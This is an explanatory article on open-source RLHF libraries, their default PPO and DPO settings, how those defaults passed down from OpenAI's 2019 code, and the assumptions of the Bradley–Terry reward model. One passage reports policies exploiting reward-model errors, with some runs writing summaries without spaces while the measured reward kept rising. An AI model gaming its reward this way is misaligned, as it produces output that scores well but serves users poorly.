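# Open-source RLHF libraries and the design defaults they encoded

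## What RLHF is and what a library default is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce outputs that people prefer. People compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the second model. The method became widely known through OpenAI's ChatGPT. It is now one part of post-training, everything developers do to a language model after it has learned from raw text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) places it between supervised fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward comes from a check such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

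Practitioners mostly run RLHF through open-source libraries such as TRL, trlX, DeepSpeed-Chat and OpenRLHF. To turn a method from a paper into code that anyone can run, a library's developers must settle many questions that the paper left open, and researchers who build on the library inherit the developers' choices. Some of these choices affect results, and it is often hard to tell from a published study which ones its conclusion depends on.

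### The three steps, on one Reddit post

The standard form of RLHF comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT. It followed earlier OpenAI work on summarisation, which is still the easiest task for seeing how the method works because summaries are short. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced the summarisation work openly in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* and printed what the model wrote at each stage about the same Reddit post. The writer of the post, who is 22 and has been with a girlfriend for five years, has developed feelings for a friend and wants to know how to get rid of those feelings. The prompt is the post followed by "TL;DR:", the Reddit convention for introducing a summary.

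Before any of the three steps, a model with one billion parameters has learned to continue text, so it continues the post instead of summarising it. It repeats the title, adds an answer of its own, and then keeps returning to the phrase "you're in a relationship" until it reaches the length limit.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good answers, and the model trains on them with the same next-token prediction as before. Huang and colleagues used 116,722 Reddit posts with human summaries. After this step, the model writes a single sentence about having feelings for a friend and not knowing how to forget them, then stops without mentioning the girlfriend.

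In the second step, people pick the better of two summaries of the same post, and a reward model learns from their choices. Huang and colleagues added a layer that outputs a single number to the fine-tuned model, then trained it on 92,858 comparisons to give the preferred summary the higher number. The loss is based on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response is a logistic function of the difference in scores. The reward model only approximates the labellers' judgments. The largest one, with 6.9 billion parameters, agreed with them on about 69 percent of held-out comparisons, many of which involved kinds of summary absent from its training data.

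The third step is the reinforcement learning. The model, now called the policy, writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and PPO, an algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy, makes high-scoring summaries more likely. The quantity that PPO maximises is the score minus a penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

Here x is the prompt, y the response and r the reward model's score. The policy gives the response probability π, and the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from the first step, gives it probability π_ref. The coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose a summary scores 2.87 and the logarithm is 20, which means the policy gives the summary a far higher probability than the reference model does. With β at 0.05, the penalty is 1.00 and the reward is 1.87. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026),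 code usually applies the score once, at the end of the response, and spreads the penalty over the tokens.

After this step, the policy's summary of the Reddit post mentions the five years, the new feelings and the question of what to do. The 6.9-billion-parameter reward model scores this summary 2.87, compared with −6.72 for the untrained model's text, −3.42 for the fine-tuned model's sentence and −1.66 for the human-written summary. The human summary's lower score is a reason to treat the scores with care, since they predict labellers' judgments and the policy was trained to score highly.

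The penalty exists because a policy can find responses that score well only through the reward model's errors. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used it to keep the policy varied and within the range where the reward model is still valid, and, in their tasks on writing style, to keep the text coherent and on topic. It does not always work. In two of Huang and colleagues' runs with the smallest model, the policy drifted far from the reference model and began to write summaries without spaces between the words. The reward rose even after the penalty was subtracted, but a GPT model acting as judge preferred these summaries to the human-written ones less than 20 percent of the time.

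InstructGPT applied the same recipe to general instructions, with about 13,000 prompts for the first step, 33,000 for the second and 31,000 for the third. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to label the data. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the model follows the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly these labellers and the researchers, rather than any broader notion of human values.

### Four models in memory

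The third step takes a lot of computing resources, partly because the program has to hold three language models in memory at once, or four in the full arrangement.

| Model | What it does in the third step | Does the step change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the responses | Yes |
| Reference model | Gives the probability it would have assigned to each token the policy wrote | No |
| Reward model | Reads the prompt and the response and returns one number | Usually not |
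| Value model | Predicts at each token how much reward is still to come | Yes |

A fifty-token summary gets a single score at its end, so PPO needs an estimate of how much each token contributed. The value model provides one by predicting the final score after each token. If the prediction rises after a token, that token was probably a good one. Huang and colleagues started the value model from the reward model, which had itself started from the fine-tuned model, so all four networks in their set-up descend from the first step.

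Two later methods need fewer models. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model or a value model. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops the value model and instead compares several responses to the same prompt.

### What a library adds to a paper

A paper on RLHF typically contains the equation above, a description of the data and a few numbers, which is not enough to run the training. In one of the field's founding papers, Ziegler and colleagues reported their learning rates, batch sizes and number of training episodes. For the other PPO parameters, they used the "default values" in code that other researchers had released in 2017.

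TRL, a library maintained by Hugging Face, is built around trainer classes, each of which contains a complete training procedure. An early PPO trainer, according to Hugging Face's *Trainer* page for version 0.9.6, "largely follows the structure" of Ziegler and colleagues' paper; the current one builds on Huang and colleagues' work. The user gives the trainer a model and a dataset and starts it. The opening example on Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* page does this in a few lines of Python, none of which contains a number that affects the training.

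The numbers come from a configuration class, which for DPO has more than 130 settings, each with a default value. A user who runs the opening example unchanged trains with a β of 0.1, a learning rate of 1e-6, a logistic loss, and three passes over the data, with each text cut to its first 1,024 tokens.

Third, a library adds example scripts, which combine a trainer, a dataset and a set of options into a command that the user can copy. TRL also keeps a list of settings for reproducing particular papers, Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, which can record details that a reader of the paper would miss. For GSPO, a variant of GRPO, the list sets the penalty weight to zero, citing a comment in a code discussion on GitHub, but it takes the clipping ranges from a numbered section of the paper.

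### Value, structural and hidden defaults

Pan (2026), in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, defines a default strictly, as a feature that is on when the user changes no settings. Very few new methods meet this definition. Pan traced 1,598 papers from January 2025 to June 2026 that each proposed a general training method. Seven libraries had together adopted 37 of these methods, and only one of the 37 was on unconditionally.

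The strict definition fits a value default, the number or option that a run uses when the user sets nothing. For example, TRL's PPO trainer generates responses of 53 tokens by default. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* page gives no reason for the number, but it almost certainly comes from Huang and colleagues' Reddit data, where the longest human summary is 53 tokens. Someone who trains a chat assistant with this trainer and changes nothing will get answers that break off after about forty words. This default probably does little harm, because the cutoff is obvious.

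A library also steers its users through the components it contains. A structural default is a component that is the obvious choice because the library supplies it ready-made. For example, a newcomer with a file of preference pairs might open the overview page, Hugging Face's *TRL*, to find a method that learns from a fixed dataset. Among the preference trainers there, BCO, CPO, KTO and ORPO are marked as experimental, but DPO is not. The newcomer can still pick any of them, or implement another method from its paper, but DPO requires no extra decision. In Pan's scheme, DPO would be a selectable option rather than a default. However, Pan also observes that a library determines whether using a method takes one configuration change or a separate project, and this difference in effort draws users to structural defaults.

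Hidden defaults, which are choices written into the code and not offered as settings, are the hardest to see. A typical reward model produces a number at every token of a response. Huang and colleagues' code uses only the number at the end-of-text token, and they found that the numbers at other tokens were almost always negative and not valid as scores. TRL's PPO trainer follows their implementation, and its configuration has no setting for where to read the score, so a user could read every option without learning that there had been a choice.

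### Defaults, recommendations and findings

A default is the setting a library uses if the user does nothing. Sometimes it is also the recommended setting. For example, the default temperature for DiscoPOP, one of the alternative losses in the DPO trainer, is the value its paper recommends. But a default can also differ from the recommendation. Since only the score at the end token is valid, a response that never ends has no proper score, and Hugging Face recommends penalizing such responses by a fixed amount. The PPO trainer leaves this penalty off by default, while the example commands on the same page turn it on. Two people can therefore use the same library for the same task and train under different rewards if one copies the command and the other builds the trainer from its defaults.

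A default can go against advice from researchers whose work the library uses elsewhere. If a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) has no padding token to fill out short texts, the DPO trainer uses the end token instead. Huang and colleagues advise against this common practice because fine-tuning code may then ignore the end token along with the padding, so the model never learns to stop. Whether this happens in a given trainer depends on how its code identifies padding, which users can't tell from the setting's name.

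A finding, by contrast, requires someone to vary the choice and measure the effect. Huang and colleagues did this for reward whitening, an optional step that divides the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation. With whitening, the summaries were shorter and the judge preferred them less often. At equal length, the difference in preference largely disappeared. TRL's default of leaving whitening off is consistent with this result but isn't evidence for it. The experiment covered one summarisation task and one family of models.

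Libraries document the evidence for some of their defaults. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* page states that the trainer sets the penalty weight to zero and that this departs from the original method. It names several studies that found the penalty was not essential, so readers can check the evidence and disagree with the choice.

### When a choice is an unexamined assumption

A choice is an unexamined assumption of a study if and only if the study relies on it, neither justifies nor varies it, and could have reached a different conclusion with a different choice. Relying on a choice is not a fault in itself, because every study relies on more choices than it could discuss.

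Suppose a student compares two reward models by training one policy against each, leaving the KL penalty coefficient β at 0.05 both times. The student reports that the first reward model gives the better policy, but has neither justified that value of β nor tried another. A different β might change the ranking. Doubling all of a reward model's scores has the same effect on the best policy as halving β, so a fixed β restrains a policy less when the scores are more widely spread. In Huang and colleagues' work, the largest reward model's scores varied about 40 percent more than those of the middle-sized one. The student may therefore have mistaken a difference in the strength of the penalty for a difference in the quality of the reward models.

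A default can be common without being a choice that might have changed a study's conclusion. Huang and colleagues turned off dropout, the random disabling of parts of a network during training, as Ziegler and colleagues had done before them. TRL's DPO trainer also turns it off by default, and many studies that follow the practice never mention it. But with dropout on, the same text gets a different probability each time, and neither the KL penalty nor PPO's update works properly. No researcher would defend leaving it on, so there is no reasonable alternative that might have led to a different conclusion.

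A default can be imperfect without being an unexamined assumption. The DPO trainer's limit of 1,024 tokens suits long documents poorly, because it cuts off the ends of the responses that the study is comparing. But in Huang and colleagues' training data, a post and its summary together take up at most 638 tokens, so a study on that data could keep the limit without mentioning it and lose nothing. Whether a default is an unexamined assumption depends on the study and its conclusion, so the test cannot sort a library's settings into good and bad.

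The second condition also has limits. A study that trains a model on mathematics with GRPO, keeps the penalty at zero and cites the experiments behind that default has given a reason for its choice. The citation would be a weaker reason if the reward came from a learned reward model, because one of the penalty's main purposes is to guard against such a model's errors.

Deciding whether a conclusion could change is usually the hard part, and reading the code does not always settle it. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025) compares versions of PPO that researchers had treated as equivalent and identifies three code differences among the high-performing ones. One of them explained the gaps in performance. The other two, which concerned the clipping and averaging of gradients, looked just as capable of affecting performance, but removing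 either left the gaps unchanged. Without such an experiment, the third condition rests on an argument about mechanism, like the one about the spread of the scores. Such an argument is weaker evidence than a measured change in the result.

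## The libraries, from OpenAI's 2019 code to TRL, trlX, DeepSpeed-Chat and OpenRLHF

Many of the numerical settings in today's libraries come from experiments in which OpenAI trained the language model GPT-2 to continue stories in a cheerful or vivid style. OpenAI published the experiments and their code in September 2019, and TRL began within about half a year as a rewrite of that code. The developers of later libraries mostly aimed to make the same kind of training work on larger models, and they kept some of OpenAI's settings and replaced others.

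### OpenAI's release and the first version of TRL

Ziegler and colleagues asked people to compare four texts at a time. In the style tasks, the model added 24 tokens to a book excerpt, and a labeller picked the most positive or most descriptive continuation. About 5,000 such choices were enough. Summarisation took 60,000, and the result was less satisfying. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) explains that the labellers preferred sentences copied whole from the source text, so the models learned to copy.

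The public code covered less than the paper. It supported only the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, while the main experiments used a 774-million-parameter version. It also left out online data collection, in which people judge fresh samples from the policy during training and the researchers retrain the reward model on those judgments. Online collection made no clear difference in the style tasks, but for Reddit summaries labellers preferred the policy trained with it 71 percent of the time. The released code used a simpler procedure that finishes the reward model before reinforcement learning starts. The later libraries are built around the same procedure, probably because a library can't supply the labellers that online collection needs throughout training, rather than because OpenAI left it out.

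By 2023 hardly anyone could run the original code. In a blog post that preceded their paper on summarisation, Huang and colleagues reported that the code needed an old version of the TensorFlow framework and eight graphics processors of one particular type, in a machine that only Amazon rented out, at about $31 an hour. Some of OpenAI's data had also been lost or corrupted, so they used substitute data and matched the original learning curves on the style tasks almost exactly. They did not try to reproduce the summarisation results, because a run took almost four days and the training was brittle.

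Most people therefore met OpenAI's method through TRL. Leandro von Werra wrote the first version in PyTorch, the framework that most researchers now use. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (March 2026) dates the first commit to more than six years earlier, so early 2020 at the latest. PyPI's *Welcome to Transformer Reinforcement Learning (trl)*, the package page for version 0.0.2, describes a library that supported only GPT-2 and had one trainer, for PPO, which took a prompt, a response and a reward.

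This first version had no trainer for reward models and used no human feedback. In its main example, GPT-2 learned to write positive film reviews, with a ready-made sentiment classifier supplying the reward. According to Weights & Biases' *Transformer Reinforcement Learning*, the model wrote 256 reviews per round, and the demonstration took about two hours on one GPU. The example is much closer to OpenAI's sentiment task than to training a chat assistant.

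Von Werra also kept OpenAI's design, which makes the value model an extra output on the policy instead of a separate network. This saves memory because the program holds one fewer model, but it means the value model can't be initialized from the reward model, as it was in later work by Huang and colleagues. TRL's current PPO trainer takes a separate value model.

TRL moved to Hugging Face, and its developers added support for other language models and for training on several processors, then trainers for reward models, DPO and GRPO. By version 1.0, it implemented more than 75 post-training methods.

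### Libraries for larger models

CarperAI, a research group whose members also worked at Stability AI and EleutherAI, built trlX because TRL was then a small-scale library. In *trlX*, Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) describe three kinds of intended user: people with one GPU, people with several in one machine, and people with many machines. People with one GPU get features that save memory, such as freezing most of the model's layers so that the policy and the reference model can share them. People with many machines can train models of 70 billion parameters, which the paper describes as unprecedented for open-source RLHF.

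CarperAI's Weights & Biases tutorial, *Implementing RLHF*, states that trlX abstracts the reinforcement learning stage of Ziegler and colleagues' method so that researchers can focus on high-level choices instead of boilerplate code. In trlX, the user supplies the reward. CarperAI's README for the library, *Transformer Reinforcement Learning X*, opens its instructions with a reward function that counts how often the word "cats" appears in a text, and it refers users who want to train a reward model to a separate library, autocrit.

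trlX also offered a way around PPO. Implicit Language Q-Learning (ILQL) learns from a fixed set of responses with rewards attached, so the policy doesn't have to write anything during training. Havrilla and colleagues gave each preferred response a reward of +1 and each rejected one −1. This worked better than using a reward model's scores, perhaps because the reward model sometimes ranked a pair the wrong way round. On summaries, ILQL did slightly worse than PPO at a fraction of the computing cost. On helpfulness, human annotators preferred the ILQL models to their fine-tuned starting points at least 60 percent of the time, as they did the PPO models.

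ILQL therefore had the main practical attractions of DPO, but Hugging Face's overview page for TRL does not list it, so a newcomer to TRL is unlikely to come across it. Havrilla and colleagues did not test ILQL against DPO, so its absence from the page is not evidence that it works less well.

DeepSpeed-Chat came from the Microsoft team behind DeepSpeed, a library for training large models. *DeepSpeed-Chat* (Yao, Aminabadi and colleagues, 2023) set out to replicate InstructGPT's three steps one for one, including two features that other projects had often dropped. The first averages the policy's weights over the course of training, and the second mixes next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning to keep the model from losing abilities it already had. Both were optional in InstructGPT, and the developers included them because InstructGPT's creators had reported benefits.

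Yao and colleagues aimed DeepSpeed-Chat at data scientists with limited resources and stressed the low cost of training. A single command runs all three steps. They gave figures of nine hours and $290 for the third step with a 13-billion-parameter model on eight rented GPUs. Those figures cover one pass over a particular dataset, with prompts and answers of 256 tokens each.

The DeepSpeed-Chat command pairs a 13-billion-parameter policy with a 350-million-parameter reward model, about 37 times smaller, and the example for a 66-billion-parameter policy uses the same small reward model. The paper describes the reward model as usually smaller than the policy, whereas Huang and colleagues built theirs from the same fine-tuned model as the policy. A small reward model makes the second step, reward model training, very fast, at 15 minutes in the 13-billion example. Yao and colleagues present sample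 conversations to show the quality of the result, but these don't show what a larger reward model would have changed.

By 2024, the difficulty was fitting four models of 70 billion parameters into memory. *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), from the OpenRLHF team, ByteDance, Tencent, NetEase and Alibaba, addressed this by combining three existing tools. Ray spreads the policy, reference, reward and value models over different processors, vLLM generates the responses quickly, and DeepSpeed does the training. Generation speed matters because this step took about 80 percent of the training time in the paper's measurements.

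OpenRLHF's developers also built in what they call implementation tricks for PPO. The library reads the reward only at the end-of-text token, starts the value model from the reward model, normalises the rewards, gives the value model a higher learning rate than the policy, and freezes the policy for an initial period. Hu and colleagues give stability as the reason for all of these tricks but do not test them individually. Some, such as reading the reward at the end token, agree with Huang and colleagues' findings.

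Two more libraries serve the largest training runs. One, verl, began at ByteDance and also uses Ray. According to Hugging Face's comparison, it has been tested on a model with 671 billion parameters. Nvidia maintains the other, NeMo RL.

The developers compared their libraries mainly on speed, size and features. Yao and colleagues reported that DeepSpeed-Chat had between 1.4 and 10.5 times the throughput of a Hugging Face set-up on one machine. Havrilla and colleagues found trlX about as fast as DeepSpeed-Chat on small models. Hu and colleagues tuned DeepSpeed-Chat as well as they could, fixed some of its bugs, and still found OpenRLHF 1.8 to 2.5 times faster.

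The quality tests for trlX and OpenRLHF compared a trained policy with the fine-tuned model it started from. Human annotators preferred trlX's larger PPO models to their starting points on more than 70 percent of summaries. For OpenRLHF, GPT-4 preferred the PPO model on about 64 percent of 160 prompts. Results like these show that an implementation learns something, but not which library's settings are better, because the models, data and judges all differ.

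### The default values

The table compares the PPO settings of five versions of these libraries with those in OpenAI's 2019 code. The OpenAI numbers come from Ziegler and colleagues' paper and Huang and colleagues' reading of the code. Only the TRL and verl columns contain actual default values. The trlX column shows the settings Havrilla and colleagues list for their own runs, and the OpenRLHF column combines an example script with the settings of one experiment. An asterisk marks a match with OpenAI's code. Empty cells are outside the comparison.

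| Setting | OpenAI code, 2019, style tasks | TRL 0.11.0 | TRL, current | trlX runs, 2023 | OpenRLHF examples, 2024 | verl 0.4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting β | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Does β adapt? | Yes, towards a divergence of 6 | Yes, towards 6* | No | Lists a target of 6* | | Optional |
| Discount (weight of later rewards) | 1 | 1* | 1* | 1* | | |
| GAE λ (used in crediting tokens) | Not in the paper | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | | |
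| Clip range (limit on each update) | 0.2 | 0.2* | 0.2* | | 0.2* | 0.2* |
| Value coefficient (weight of the value model's loss) | Not in the paper | 0.1 | 0.1 | | | |
| PPO epochs (passes over each batch) | 4 | 4* | 4* | 4* | 1 | 1 |
| Learning rate of the policy | 1.41e-5 | 1.41e-5* | 3e-6 | 5e-6 | 5e-7 | 1e-6 |

The older TRL trainer matches OpenAI's code on every comparable setting except the starting β. Both use a horizon of 10,000, which controls how quickly β adapts. The most telling match is the learning rate, 1.41e-5. Two teams might both settle on 0.2 or 4, but 1.41e-5 is too odd a number to choose independently. The TRL package page also credits Ziegler and colleagues, so there is little doubt that the learning rate came from OpenAI's code.

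OpenAI had used a learning rate of 1.41e-5 only for the style tasks. For summarisation, Ziegler and colleagues halved it to 7.07e-6. TRL adopted the higher rate as its default, probably because von Werra's film-review example was also a style task. OpenAI also updated the policy on 1,024 texts at a time in the style tasks, while TRL 0.11.0 uses 128. Someone who trained a summariser with the older TRL defaults therefore used twice the learning rate and a quarter of the batch size that OpenAI chose for summaries. We don't know whether this did any harm, since the best learning rate also depends on the model. TRL's configuration did not include a note that the rate had been chosen for GPT-2 and short stories.

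Adam, the usual algorithm for turning gradients into updates, can behave differently in TensorFlow and PyTorch even with the same settings, because the two apply a small constant in slightly different ways. Huang and colleagues recorded data from OpenAI's code and ran the first two epochs of training with each version. With PyTorch's version, the policy moved about six times as far, by their measure of divergence, and hit the clipping limit 4.4 times as often. The smallest GPT-2 ended up performing about the same either way, but a larger one was less stable early in training with PyTorch's version. Users of TRL's older trainer who specified no optimizer got PyTorch's Adam with OpenAI's learning rate, which made the choice of Adam version a hidden default.

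The current TRL trainer is instead based on Huang and colleagues' work on summarisation, and its defaults changed accordingly. β fell from 0.2 to 0.05 and no longer adapts, and the learning rate fell to 3e-6. Hugging Face reports one benchmark of the new trainer, on Reddit summaries with a one-billion-parameter model. A GPT-4o mini judge preferred the trained policy's summaries 64.7 percent of the time, compared with 33.0 percent for the fine-tuned model's. The command for that run sets the learning rate to its default and leaves β unset, so the result is evidence that these defaults work for the task they came from. If a paper reports "TRL's default PPO settings" without a version number, readers can't tell which of the two sets it used.

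The clip range is 0.2 throughout the table, but this is weak evidence that RLHF libraries copied it from one another. Ziegler and colleagues don't list it among the parameters they chose, so it was presumably one of the "default values" they took from the 2017 code. The newer libraries vary more in the number of passes over each batch. OpenRLHF's experiment and verl both use one pass, while OpenAI used four.

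The β values are harder to compare than the row suggests, because β's effect depends on the spread of the scores, which the libraries scale differently. OpenAI's code normalised the scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. TRL 0.11.0 has an option to scale them, but it is off by default. Havrilla and colleagues divided the rewards by a running estimate of the rewards' standard deviation, and OpenRLHF's example script turns normalisation on. TRL's 0.2 is therefore not necessarily a stronger penalty than OpenAI's 0.15.

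trlX shows how far a setting can drift even within one library. The class that holds its PPO settings, as trlX's documentation presents it, has no default for the starting β, the discount or λ, so a user who builds the configuration by hand has to choose each one. But the README has users import a ready-made default configuration and change only what they need. An example configuration from January 2023, in Weights & Biases' *trlx*, starts β at 0.2. Havrilla and colleagues' paper gives 0.005 in the main text, for both of its tasks, and 0.01 in the appendix that lists all the settings. The highest of these numbers is 40 times the lowest, and a reader who wants to repeat the paper's runs has to guess between two of them.

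In verl, the value 0.001 applies only if the KL penalty is on. The penalty can be added to the reward or to the loss. The configuration in verl's documentation turns off the loss penalty. nano-verl's *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)*, which repeats much of verl's documentation, lists the reward penalty as off by default. If verl has the same default, an unmodified PPO run has no KL penalty.

DeepSpeed-Chat has no column because Yao and colleagues give such settings only in the code. Their paper refers readers to a file in the repository for the details of the benchmark. Anyone who wants to know which β a DeepSpeed-Chat model was trained with has to find the version of the code that was used and read it.

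### What passed from one library to another

TRL's acknowledgement and its numbers both suggest that it drew on OpenAI's work. The older trainer's documentation also credits a second OpenAI release, the code for the 2020 work on summarisation. However, OpenAI's 2019 code whitened the rewards in every minibatch, while TRL 0.11.0 leaves this off.

The link from TRL to trlX is looser. CarperAI thanks von Werra for a library that "initially inspired this repo", which credits an idea, not copied files. In trlX's January 2023 configuration, the starting β of 0.2, target of 6, four epochs and learning rate of 1.4e-5 almost exactly match TRL's defaults. trlX's developers may have taken these values from TRL. They may also have used OpenAI's code directly, since their tutorial describes trlX in terms of Ziegler and colleagues' method.

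Reward models have a different history. TRL's first version had no reward-model code for trlX to inherit, and trlX's main package did not include a reward-model trainer either. The reward models in the later libraries do look alike, and those of trlX and OpenRLHF have the same basic design as Huang and colleagues' reward model. But Havrilla and colleagues cite OpenAI's summarisation work for the design, Hu and colleagues cite InstructGPT, and DeepSpeed-Chat's second step also follows InstructGPT. Developers who read the same papers would arrive at the same design without seeing each other's code, so the resemblance alone is weak evidence of copying.

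The libraries' developers took their PPO settings largely from OpenAI's 2019 experiment and their reward models from its later papers. They did not keep the 2019 form of the reward model, which learned from a labeller's choice among four texts. The ready-made pipeline that newcomers found in 2023 was therefore a combination that OpenAI had not tested in that form.

Settings still carry over from one project to another in this way. The documentation for Swift, another training toolkit, lists the same β, discount, λ, clip range and value coefficient as the current TRL trainer, under the same names. OpenRLHF's *Common CLI Options* includes a starting coefficient, target and horizon for the KL penalty, the three quantities that controlled β in OpenAI's 2019 code.

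### Use and present state

Hugging Face's post on TRL v1.0 compares nine libraries as they stood at the end of March 2026. For five of them, it gives these figures:

| Library | Monthly downloads from PyPI | GitHub stars |
|---|---|---|
| TRL | 3.0 million | 17,800 |
| torchtune | 370,900 | 5,700 |
| verl | 101,600 | 20,200 |
| LLaMA-Factory | 25,600 | 69,000 |
| OpenRLHF | 3,600 | 9,200 |

The libraries rank differently by downloads and by GitHub stars, which people give to projects they like or want to remember. TRL has more than 800 times as many downloads as OpenRLHF but only about twice as many stars, and both have fewer stars than verl. LLaMA-Factory, a fine-tuning toolkit, has by far the most stars but fewer downloads than verl.

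Download counts from PyPI, the public index of Python packages, don't measure how many people use a library. An automated test that reinstalls a library every night adds about thirty downloads a month, and so does a cluster of thirty machines that each install it once. Other software can also install TRL as a dependency, without the user choosing it. The counts exclude people who copy the code from GitHub, which is the method given in the instructions for both trlX and DeepSpeed-Chat. torchtune's count is a reason for caution, because the library had 370,900 downloads in a month although its last release was eleven months old.

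Hugging Face, which maintains TRL and so has an interest in the comparison, notes that most deployments are private and that TRL's full reach is hard to measure. Still, TRL probably reaches many more people than OpenRLHF, because automated installations alone are unlikely to explain a gap of several hundredfold between the two. The figures don't show how many of those people run PPO or keep its default settings.

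trlX and DeepSpeed-Chat are both missing from the nine. trlX's README still lists PPO and ILQL as its only algorithms, without DPO or GRPO, which suggests that development stopped before those methods became standard. DeepSpeed-Chat is an application inside a repository of DeepSpeed examples. Hu and colleagues had to repair it in 2024 before its generation engine would work with LLaMA 2, a widely used family of models, and they described its support for model architectures as limited. Some people may still run either library, but a newcomer who relied on Hugging Face's comparison would not find them. Their influence now lies mostly in the models and papers that came out of them.

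TRL has also moved away from PPO, the only method in its first version. Version 1.0 divides the library into stable and experimental parts. The stable trainers cover supervised fine-tuning, DPO, reward modelling, GRPO and RLOO, which is closely related to GRPO. PPO is now experimental, and users have to import it from a separate module.

Hugging Face promises not to break the TRL trainers it labels "stable" without warning, but makes no such promise for the rest. A method becomes stable when enough people use it to justify the work of maintaining it, so the label doesn't measure how well the method works. It does affect what a newcomer tries first, which makes it a source of structural defaults. In version 1.0, a user following InstructGPT's three steps finds a stable trainer for each of the first two but has to use the experimental part of the library for the third.

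## The Bradley–Terry reward model

The libraries set β and the learning rate differently, but they train their reward models with essentially the same loss. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes it as the default objective for reward modelling on pairs of responses. The loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 to rank competitors from paired contests. In RLHF, the competitors are responses to a prompt, and people's choices decide the contests.

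### From comparisons to a loss

The model gives each response a positive strength u. Response A beats response B with probability u(A) / (u(A) + u(B)), so a response of strength 3 beats one of strength 1 three times in four. OpenAI's 2019 reward model used the same rule for four texts, dividing one strength by the sum of all four. The usual form replaces the strength with its logarithm, the score r, which can also be negative:

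P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Under the Bradley–Terry model, two responses with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73 percent chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88 percent. Only the gap matters, so adding the same number to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged.

To fit the scores, training looks for those that make the recorded choices most probable. The probability of all the choices together is the product of the probabilities for the individual pairs. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns it into a quantity to minimise. For each pair, this gives:

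loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.69 when the two responses have equal scores, 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 lower. The gradient with respect to the gap (the chosen score minus the rejected score) has magnitude 1 − σ(gap), so it is about seven times as large for a pair misordered by 2 as for a pair correctly ordered by 2. Neither the loss nor the gradient reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the scores of even well-separated pairs slightly further apart.

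Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out the assumptions about human judges under which this formula holds. They assume that each response has a fixed true value, and that each judge adds a personal bias to each value and picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley–Terry model. If it follows a normal distribution, the result is the Thurstone model of 1927, which has a very similar curve. Sun and colleagues attribute the preference for the logistic curve to its better fit to data and its mathematical convenience. They also note that the papers that established RLHF, including InstructGPT, did not state these assumptions explicitly.

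The curve predicts that 73 percent of judges will agree with the reward model when the reward gap is 1. Huang and colleagues' reward models agreed with 63 to 69 percent of held-out comparisons. Agreement rose with the gap, but not at the predicted rates, and they suspect that the variety of the held-out data explains the mismatch.

### One score, one order, one population

The model assumes that a single number can stand for everything people care about in a response. It also assumes a consistent order. If 70 percent of people prefer A to B and 70 percent prefer B to C, the gaps between scores add up, and the model implies that about 84 percent prefer A to C. It also treats all judges as one population, so disagreement between them counts as noise around a shared ranking.

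*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists two of these limits in its answer to a practice question on deriving the loss: the model gives each response a single number, and it assumes that preferences follow a consistent order. The guide adds that the model cannot represent ties and that a response's score does not depend on the alternatives.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each answer has a single score, so it cannot represent cyclic preferences. Suppose people compare three answers, each pair equally often, and A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in 70 percent of comparisons. The best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. Each answer wins 70 percent of the time against one rival and 30 percent against the other, so it wins half its comparisons overall, which is what equal scores predict. The best fit therefore gives all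 three answers the same score and predicts 50 percent for every pair. Its average loss is 0.69, compared with 0.61 for a model that could represent the 70 percent directly.

In the second example, 60 percent of people prefer A, 40 percent prefer B, and everyone is certain of their preference. The fitted gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The gap would be the same if everyone slightly preferred A but chose B by mistake 40 percent of the time.

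How much this gap changes the policy depends on β. The policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by e^(gap/β). If the reference model gives both answers equally often, a β of 1 produces A 60 percent of the time, the same share as in the population. At 0.2, the default in TRL's older PPO trainer, the share is 88 percent. At 0.05, the current default, it is 99.97 percent, so almost everyone gets A. That is reasonable if the policy can't tell people apart and the two groups care equally about the answer, but poor if the policy could have asked which answer the user wanted, or if B matters far more to the people who want it.

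### Judges who want different things

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is not part of the reward model's input, such as who the judge is. The paper proves that when there is hidden context, a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on unlimited data, with pairs drawn at random, ranks responses by Borda count. This is a voting rule that here means a response's average chance of beating the other responses. Every answer in the cycle above has a Borda count of 50 percent, so they all get the same score.

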